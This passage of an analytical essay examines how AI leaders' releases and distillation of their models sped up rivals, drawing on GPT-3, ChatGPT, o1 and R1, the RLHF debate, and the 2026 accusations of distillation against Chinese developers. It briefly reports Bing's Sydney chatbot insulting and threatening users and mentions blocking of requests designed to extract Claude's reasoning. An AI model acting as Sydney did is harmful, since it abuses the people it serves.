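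Anthropic's compromise is to show the evidence to a few outsiders. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, such as compute or training information, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them share their reasoned conclusions. Breit's arrangement of 1940 was similar in that a small circle read what the journals did not print. But those readers were working physicists who could check one another's results, whereas METR's readers mostly cannot check its findings. White accepts that the redactions make checking hard.

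Her letter, dated December 4, 2026, declined to give the committee the full report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day (Byrne (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). He argued that reasons for not publishing material do not justify withholding it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. A confidential copy would meet most of the need for scrutiny and give rivals little, provided nobody on the committee leaked it.

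## Demonstrations in AI: GPT-3, ChatGPT and reasoning models

An AI company can keep its methods secret, but rivals can see what a model does once it is on sale. Three OpenAI releases each taught rivals something different. GPT-3, in May 2020, showed that a language model improves greatly when it is made larger and trained with more compute. ChatGPT, in November 2022, showed that the public wanted a chatbot. o1, in September 2024, showed that training a model to reason at length before answering is effective, although OpenAI hid most of the method. In the investment rule, GPT-3 and o1 chiefly raised the probability of success, and ChatGPT raised the value of success.

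### GPT-3 and the bet on scale

For GPT-3, OpenAI largely reused the design of GPT-2 and made the model more than a hundred times larger. In January 2020 its researchers had published scaling laws, formulas for how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers increase its size, training data and compute. But nobody could tell from the formulas how useful a model with fewer errors would be. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples.

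Ben Cottier's case studies of nine models similar to GPT-3 suggest that DeepMind and Google were held back because they didn't realize how useful these models were and how predictably they improved with scale. Both companies already had the engineers, data and computers, according to his summary for Rethink Priorities.

DeepMind needed less persuading than Google. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push." DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3. Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, although it could have afforded to build such a model before OpenAI did.

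The seven months understate how far behind DeepMind was, because they start when OpenAI published GPT-3. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and held the paper back, partly to slow others down. By that estimate, DeepMind finished its model 14 months after OpenAI did.

While OpenAI waited, a senior employee there worried that another lab would publish first, but none did. The next comparable model to become public came from the South Korean company Naver, a year after GPT-3. Since such a project takes about three months, Cottier infers that most of the followers started after seeing GPT-3.

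### How early was GPT-3?

Cottier combined three methods to estimate that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than expected. For the first, he extended five trend lines for training compute, based on data from before GPT-3, until each reached GPT-3's level, and averaged the results.

| Trend line | Date it reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep-learning era | October 2021 | 17 | 40% |
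| Language models, recent years only | February 2021 | 9 | 20% |
| All AI systems, whole deep-learning era | February 2023 | 33 | 20% |
| All AI systems, recent years only | October 2026 | 77 | 10% |
| Only the largest systems | March 2022 | 22 | 10% |

The weighted average is 25 months. The October 2026 line accounts for almost eight of those months despite its small weight. Without it, the final estimate would drop from 11 months to about nine.

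By Cottier's second method, GPT-3 was only two months early. This method accounts for leading language models often using about ten times as much compute as the trend predicts, and Cottier thinks it comes closest to what he wanted to measure. It is fair to say that GPT-3 arrived early, but the 11-month estimate is imprecise.

He used his judgment to lower that figure to six months, his guess for the speed-up at DeepMind and Google. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, had told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not a surprise, and the large labs had been getting more interested in language models since 2018. He also widened the range because he knew almost nothing about what either lab had been planning.

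### What helped the replicators

Cottier ranks publicity as the factor that most sped up the spread of models like GPT-3. OpenAI had tried to avoid publicity by writing a deliberately dull paper and skipping the usual blog post. For six weeks few people outside the field paid attention, and Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their eventual peak. Then people with early access to the model began posting examples of it writing working software. Searches jumped in mid-July and peaked the following week.

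This case separates the effects of demonstration and publication unusually well. The paper was already available, but GPT-3 became famous only after a demonstration that anyone could understand. That fame may not have influenced the large labs, whose researchers read papers. Cottier is uncertain on this point, which is slightly at odds with his ranking.

Meta set out to copy GPT-3 and succeeded after 23 months, in May 2022, with OPT-175B. It was the first open replication, though researchers had to apply for the weights. The table gives Cottier's estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets where he has them.

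| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time to a trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

Most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run probably came from better chips, since Meta's were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Chips would have improved without GPT-3, so OpenAI's success explains little of the saving.

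Other releases also helped rivals. In September 2019 the chipmaker Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software it had developed to train a larger model similar to GPT-2. Meta used it to train OPT-175B, and several other developers used it for their own models. OpenAI never released its training software for GPT-3, but in 2021 Nvidia and its collaborators published a detailed account of how to spread training over thousands of chips. Cottier calls this process a "diffusion cascade", in which tools, datasets, smaller models and published details accumulate until others can build what the leader has not released.

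Much of this help came from other followers or from Nvidia, which sells chips and so would have had a reason to release its software even if OpenAI had abstained. The cascade therefore shortened the lag more than it added to the acceleration that OpenAI caused.

Money remained the main obstacle. The volunteers at EleutherAI got free computing from the cloud company CoreWeave, which wanted to test its hardware, but they still could not train a model as good as GPT-3. Cottier found no publicly known model of this class that academics, volunteers or very small companies had built on their own by late 2022.

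### ChatGPT and the rush to release chatbots

ChatGPT gave rivals little technical news. OpenAI took a model from its GPT-3.5 series, trained it to hold a conversation, and put it on a free website. The news was the demand. More than a million people had tried it within a week, according to Carpenter (2022), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution. Should Google be worried?*

Google reacted within weeks. On December 22, SiliconANGLE (2022) relayed a New York Times report that the company considered such tools a "code red" threat to its search engine and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended meetings to prioritize the response. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* reports that managers moved teams onto new AI products. The Decoder collected reports from early 2023 that Google planned more than 20 AI products that year and wanted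 to add generative AI within months to every service with over a billion users.

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on March 21, 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Bard was evidently unfinished. In April, Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, was himself drawing attention to its flaws, according to *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws* (Fordyce and Murray, 2023).

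Chinese companies moved about as fast. Baidu presented Ernie Bot on March 16, SenseTime and Alibaba presented chatbots in April, and iFlytek followed in May. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone at the end of August, after waiting for government approval. The three and a half months between ChatGPT's release and Ernie Bot's presentation were too short to build such a capability from nothing, and Baidu had already trained a model larger than GPT-3 in 2021. ChatGPT seems to have persuaded these companies to turn their existing research into products.

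Investors also shifted money to generative AI. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI reached about $25 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 figure, while total private investment in AI fell. Not all of that was a response to ChatGPT. Microsoft reportedly put $10 billion into OpenAI in January 2023, but the two companies had been discussing new funding before ChatGPT came out.

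### The chatbots that already existed

Several companies had chatbots they had not released. Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, and it made headlines a year later when a Google engineer said it was conscious. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow that September.

*Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes a 2025 interview in which Pichai said that, in a different world, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line." If he was counting from Bard's launch, ChatGPT led Google to release Bard a few months sooner. If he was counting from ChatGPT's launch, it sped up the release hardly at all, because that is roughly when Bard came out anyway.

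Pichai had an interest in making Google look nearly ready. He also said that the product still had a lot of issues and that people would not have accepted it from Google, which suggests that the company would have waited longer without a competitor. Its reassignment of teams also suggests this. It seems reasonable to guess that competition sped up Bard by a few months, and it could have sped up Google's AI effort as a whole by more, because the company changed its priorities as well as its release date.

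Goldman reports that by the end of 2025 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had declared a code red of his own because Google's Gemini 3 had become such a strong competitor.

The unreleased chatbots are good evidence that the technology would have existed without OpenAI's launch, but weaker evidence that it would have existed without OpenAI itself. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Irving, a senior author on the Sparrow paper, had led OpenAI's early work on training language models with human feedback. LaMDA is the best example of a chatbot with separate origins, and Google built it without that technique.

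### The dispute over human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 as a first step toward making more powerful systems safe. After ChatGPT's release, some people who shared his concerns about safety said the technique had hastened the danger by making chatbots commercially viable.

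Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defended the work. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his part in RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over about three years, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3 percent of three years is about three days). He guessed that it had brought a "ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week, which he did not consider a major downside.

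His main argument was that the public attention would have come anyway. Models had improved a great deal since GPT-3 without the public noticing, and ChatGPT made the improvement visible because it was easy to access and built for conversation. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have worked about as well. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in autumn 2023 that if ChatGPT had not drawn that attention, GPT-4 probably would have, or failing that GPT-4.5. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT.

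But GPT-4 was also OpenAI's model. The fact that it would have caused the same stir as ChatGPT shows that the ChatGPT launch mattered little, but it doesn't show that OpenAI mattered little.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, gave the fullest reply. He argued that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had set it up. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He reasoned that if the technique had been about to arrive anyway, independent teams should have been using it. Christiano answered that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was unconvinced because he thought Schulman also had safety motives and might have been talked out of it.

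Habryka also estimated that ChatGPT's effect was comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Christiano at first called this unreasonable, because also crediting similar sums to GPT-3, Google's decisions, better chips and so on would soon exceed all the variation to be explained. Another commenter pointed out that such effects can legitimately add up to more than the whole. For example, if a company needed both of its founders to succeed, its entire success depended on each of them.

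Christiano and Habryka moved closer to agreement once it became clear that Habryka was counting all spending on AI, which he put at $200–500 billion a year. $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent of that. Christiano accepted the figure and estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, powerful AI would come one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly toward powerful AI than most AI spending does, and because he saw some chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race.

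In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some users. Habryka, relying on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, took its behavior as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF did not produce a sellable product. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and that older models without RLHF lacked some of its faults. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a sellable chatbot needed RLHF.

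Christiano also thinks that part of any speed-up is eventually lost. He told the podcast that if a slowdown delays progress by a year, developers will later pick up the easy improvements they missed and make up half to two-thirds of the delay. By the same reasoning, a demonstration that moves today's work forward by a year would bring powerful AI only four to six months closer. This is a guess, but it explains how ChatGPT could have brought rivals' products forward by months and powerful AI by only weeks.

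Both men's estimates are above zero, so both reject the claim that there was no effect. But Christiano said on the podcast that RLHF was going to happen at some point and that his work on it was "mostly a case of acceleration." In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen (2025) broadens the critics' complaint, arguing that much work on making AI systems behave as intended speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities.

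The number of new entrants may be a better measure than weeks. Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field was probably more important, and Habryka worried about the number of companies. Two of the Chinese companies that followed o1 most quickly, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did not exist when ChatGPT came out.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, trying approaches and correcting its own mistakes. OpenAI said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and published graphs in which accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose with more training and with more time to think. It did not publish the details of the training. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly for competitive reasons, since a rival could have trained a model on the full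 text.

Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what kind of approach it was. Their own reasoning models soon followed.

| Developer | Model | Release | Time after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | Late November 2024 | 11 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 14 weeks |
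| DeepSeek | R1 | January 20, 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | January 20, 2025 | 19 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 24 weeks |

R1 mattered most to other followers, because DeepSeek released the weights and a paper describing the method. The method was simpler than many had expected. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers, rewarded it mainly for getting them right, and let it develop its own way of reasoning. The paper also reported that two more elaborate approaches, scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps, had failed. OpenAI's hints had evidently not been enough for DeepSeek to rule out these approaches without trying them.

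R1 also appears to have taken less compute to train. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1. But for the o1 figure, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI started from its existing model GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added relatively little. If so, the tenfold gap mostly reflects how much compute each company had used to train the underlying model, so it is poor evidence that copying the reasoning method took a tenth of the compute needed to invent it.

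DeepSeek was already working on mathematical reasoning before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. In February of that year, it published a paper that introduced GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. The press had also been reporting since November 2023 on a reasoning breakthrough at OpenAI, code-named Q* and later Strawberry. Some rivals may have started because of these reports, in which case counting from o1's release understates how long they took.

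An Epoch AI writer has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic either had already done most of the work or found the method very easy to reproduce once it knew the method worked. Its first public reasoning model still came more than five months after o1, so release dates are a poor guide to when a company first had a capability. OpenAI, too, had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it.

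DeepSeek and Moonshot released their models on the same day, and both used a similarly simple recipe. Several teams may already have been converging on the idea, or two capable teams may have seen the same announcement in September and needed the same four months to respond. Only dated records of when each project began, and how many people worked on it before and after September 12, could distinguish these explanations, and the companies have not published them. The GRPO paper makes it unlikely that DeepSeek started from nothing, but it had a working preview ten weeks after o1, which suggests that the announcement at least made reasoning its top priority.

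## Distillation: training a rival model on the leader's answers

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a rival can also use the method to train its own model. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning partly to prevent this. In 2026 American AI companies, and then the American government, accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

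A rival can distill a model only if someone has built it and its owner lets others use it. The pioneers could therefore have prevented distillation from saving followers any time, either by not building the model or by keeping it to themselves.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They worked at Google and wanted to transfer the skill of a large network, the teacher, to a small one, the student, that could serve many users cheaply.

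Ordinary training gives a network only the right answer for each example. Once trained, the network also assigns some probability to every wrong answer. Given a photograph of a BMW, it might assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". A student network trained on these relative probabilities learns something about which things resemble each other.

Such small numbers barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called the temperature, T. A network first computes a raw score z for each possible answer and then converts the scores into probabilities:

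q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Normally T is 1. Suppose the teacher's scores are 10, 5 and 0.

| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.3% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 5 | 0.7% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.0% |

The student then trains to make this loss as small as possible:

L = (1 − w) × T² × [−Σ_i p_i log q_i] + w × [−log q_correct]

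The first bracket compares the teacher's probabilities p with the student's probabilities q, both at the high temperature, and is smallest when they match. The second, at a temperature of 1, is the usual penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. The weight w sets the balance between them, and a low w generally worked best. The factor T² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the training signal from the first bracket by about that much.

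In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one setting, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for other digits.

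### Training on sampled answers

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so a developer that owns the teacher can apply the same loss at each step. A paying customer cannot. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial interfaces do not expose the information this requires. The customer gets text, and people now use "distillation" loosely for training on that text:

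1. Collect questions in an area where the student is weak.
2. Put them to the teacher and store its answers.
3. Throw out the bad answers, for example by checking the mathematics or running the code.
4. Train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

The loss is the one developers use for any text, except that the teacher has written the text:

L = −Σ_t log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

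Here x is the question, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives that token. The student learns which token the teacher produced but not how probable the alternatives were, so it gets less information from each example than in the original method.

Customers can also use the leader's model to grade their own model's attempts or to write practice tasks for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses. Customers cannot get the leader's weights, training data or training code, and with most leading models they no longer get the full reasoning behind an answer.

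Rivals get some of the leaders' answers for free because people post them online. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, acknowledges that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose at that stage.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The best public measurements come from DeepSeek's distillation of its own model, R1. The company used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and trained existing open-weight models on them, including several versions of Alibaba's Qwen. It did not give these models any reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

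| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
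| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The largest student kept most of R1's ability. The smallest beat GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, at mathematics but did much worse at science and programming. Its science score is not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing on a four-choice test.

DeepSeek also compared distillation with training without a teacher. Its researchers took the same Qwen model with 32 billion weights and ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on it. That version solved 47.0 percent of the competition problems, against 72.6 percent for the distilled one, and did worse on the other three tests too. The paper adds that reinforcement learning of this kind takes enormous computing power.

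A follower can still make progress without training on the leader's answers. To rule out the possibility that its model had already learned from o1's answers, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with a small Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, the month before OpenAI released o1. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen model solved 22.3 percent of the competition problems, while Alibaba's own finished version solved 7.9 percent.

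An outsider distilling a closed model would probably get worse results than these, mainly because R1 shows its reasoning in full, whereas a customer of a closed model usually sees only a summary. DeepSeek's paper describes plain training on sampled text, which an outsider could also do, although Epoch AI says the student models had access to the teacher's full probabilities.

### How much compute it saves

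In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation helps a developer with far less compute than the leaders. For the R1 students, distillation seemed to reduce the compute needed for basic training by a factor of a hundred or more on the mathematics test, but only by a factor of several on the science test. This suggests that a student can do very well on one kind of test without matching its teacher in general.

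Epoch AI therefore looked for models that had kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models it distilled them from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can save compute several-fold but probably not tenfold. If a leader has ten times a follower's compute and distillation cuts what the follower needs to a third, the follower still needs more than three times the compute it has to catch up.

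The student's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. Factual knowledge suffers most, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that depend on recalling facts. Lambert says that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse for reasons nobody predicted, so developers have to experiment to find what works.

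A follower also still has to do its own reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that the attempts the developer rewards have to come from the model being trained, so a rival cannot buy them from the leader, and that producing them takes most of the compute. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that distills other companies' models, argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point for reinforcement learning and that the large gains in ability come afterwards.

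The same researcher thinks Chinese developers could replace the distilled data if they had to. China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, but managing people is slower and far more expensive than querying a model. If so, distillation saves developers the extra time needed to get the data from people instead of a model, which is less than the time needed to work out everything in the data from scratch.

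Distillation doesn't necessarily keep a follower behind its teacher, though. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, said that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer reliably true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu AI's GLM 5.1. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he attributes largely to Anthropic's having distilled Sonnet well from Opus.

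### The accusations of 2026

When R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' reasoning. It later complained to Congress about Chinese competitors in a statement that the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates to February 12, 2026. Eleven days after that statement, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, and said it had traced each campaign to a company with high confidence.

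The reported numbers grew over the year. In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report named seven laboratories, and *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists figures for five of them.

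| Developer | Exchanges in Anthropic's February post | Exchanges in its September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu AI | | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

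Because the periods differ, the table cannot rank the companies. Some of the growth may also reflect better detection.

Lambert estimated that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges in the February post totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek's student models had needed only about 4 billion, and the comparable training set for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion, so he thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would make a negligible difference to its next model.

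MiniMax's distillation campaign is the best evidence of how closely a follower can depend on a leader's product. Anthropic reported that when it released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

On September 8 the American government itself made the accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu AI (under its newer name, Z.AI). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said it significantly shortened development times and lowered costs. They also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

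The advisory lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but the list cannot explain how DeepSeek caught up with o1 in January 2025.

China's commerce ministry responded the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American companies that have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on this pretext, but did not address the exchanges Anthropic had counted.

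Some of this distillation is publicly documented. In November Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports the findings. In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and built 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. They warned in the same paper that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through Chinese industry, but did not tell companies to distill American models.

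### The main reason, or one of several?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in the answer it gave.

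The volumes support the official's claim, because Alibaba is unlikely to have run 151 million exchanges in three months if they were of little use. But the figures measure effort rather than results, and nobody has published a comparison of a leading Chinese model with and without the distilled data.

The technical evidence favors the other answer. A several-fold saving would make distillation one of the most valuable single techniques a follower has, but by Epoch AI's estimate it doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, and it doesn't replace reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published its algorithm for that stage before o1 existed. In Lambert's judgment, distillation is not a crucial factor in what Chinese developers can do, and its effect would be hard to express as months of lag. (Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure.)

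The two explanations also overlap. Distilled data is more useful to a developer that is good at reinforcement learning, because it gives that stage a better starting point. Without either the data or the engineering skill, the developer could lose a large part of its progress, so people who credit distillation and people who credit engineering may be counting the same months of progress.

Anthropic's tighter restrictions of autumn 2026 could test whether distillation is the main reason Chinese models have been catching up. If it is, they should soon fall further behind, especially in skills such as operating software tools, for which Claude's answers have been a popular source of training data. The test will be imperfect, because the US government tightened its limits on chips at about the same time and other American models are still on sale.

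### Can the leader close the channel?

After August 1945 the United States could not take back the news that an atomic bomb worked. An AI company has more control over distillation, because its rivals need continuing access to each new model. The company can decide not to build a model, keep it private, or sell it under restrictions.

Terms of use are the mildest restriction. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Anthropic also does not sell Claude commercially in China. But distillation itself is not illegal, and a contract is hard to enforce against a company in another country. According to Lambert, academics and small American developers worried a lot about such terms in 2022 and 2023, then stopped when no company took action against them. When American officials raised the issue with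 Chinese regulators in July 2026, the regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

Hiding a model's reasoning makes each answer less useful to a distiller. Google first showed users Gemini's reasoning and later hid it, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation was the likely motive. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that Anthropic measured the effect on models distilled from Claude Opus 4.8. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 percent. Training on summaries evidently still helps a good deal, though how much is unclear without the model's score before training.

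In October 2026 Anthropic announced stronger defenses. It now limits access to Claude's reasoning more tightly, blocks requests designed to extract it, and bans accounts that repeatedly send them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers were getting 90 to 99 percent less data. That figure presumably covers only the distillers Anthropic can identify.

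Such defenses cost money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The company acknowledged that the industry's incentives usually favor doing nothing, because distillers are paying customers. Some legitimate developers also had to change their software. The American agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the answers make poor training data. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing why.

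The surest way for a leader to prevent distillation is to keep its best models inside the company or sell them only to selected customers. Epoch AI cites this as one reason distillation may not let followers keep up. Lambert doubts that any leading company will soon stop selling access through an API, because it is too basic a part of the business. A restricted release also protects only the models it covers. The think tank CNAS (2026) argues that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distill, and a developer that has stored a million good answers can keep training on them after the leader cuts off its access.

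One company alone cannot stop distillation while others sell models of similar quality. Anthropic warned that distillers would switch to less protected models, and Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a mechanism to coordinate against distillation. The no-difference claim is therefore strongest here for a company whose model has close substitutes. Lambert notes that many models are now good enough at mathematics to serve as teachers, but in early 2026 he thought none quite matched Claude Opus 4.6 at working as an agent.

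The claim is much weaker for the American companies as a group. Anthropic argued in a February post that Chinese developers' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models." Anthropic had a reason to stress this, since it wanted to show that export controls on chips were working better than they seemed to be. But if Anthropic is right, the Chinese developers would have progressed more slowly had the American companies abstained, even if they would have kept going, as Amodei argues.

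## What a follower still has to supply for itself

In the cases so far, the pioneers' help was nearly all information: a reason to pay for a project, a drawing, a paper, a batch of answers from a better model. If a rival lacks something else, more information won't help it succeed much sooner. The claim that a pioneer makes no difference is then nearly true, in the sense that its success has no effect on when the rival succeeds.

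A rival with a stolen drawing still has to supply everything else needed to build the weapon. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country must have to build a nuclear weapon besides the will. The list includes plutonium or enriched uranium, processing plants, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, money, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project.

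### Skills that each program had to relearn

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that bomb design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which they define as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). For example, most people who ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would teach a child to do it. Newcomers have to learn such skills from someone who has them or by trial and error.

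Their article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*, starts with how badly the American physicists underestimated the task. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. The first plan for Los Alamos had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physics had been mostly right, but the engineering was much harder than anyone expected. For example, the scientists had assumed they could get a suitable gun from the military for the simpler kind of bomb, but they ended up designing most of it themselves.

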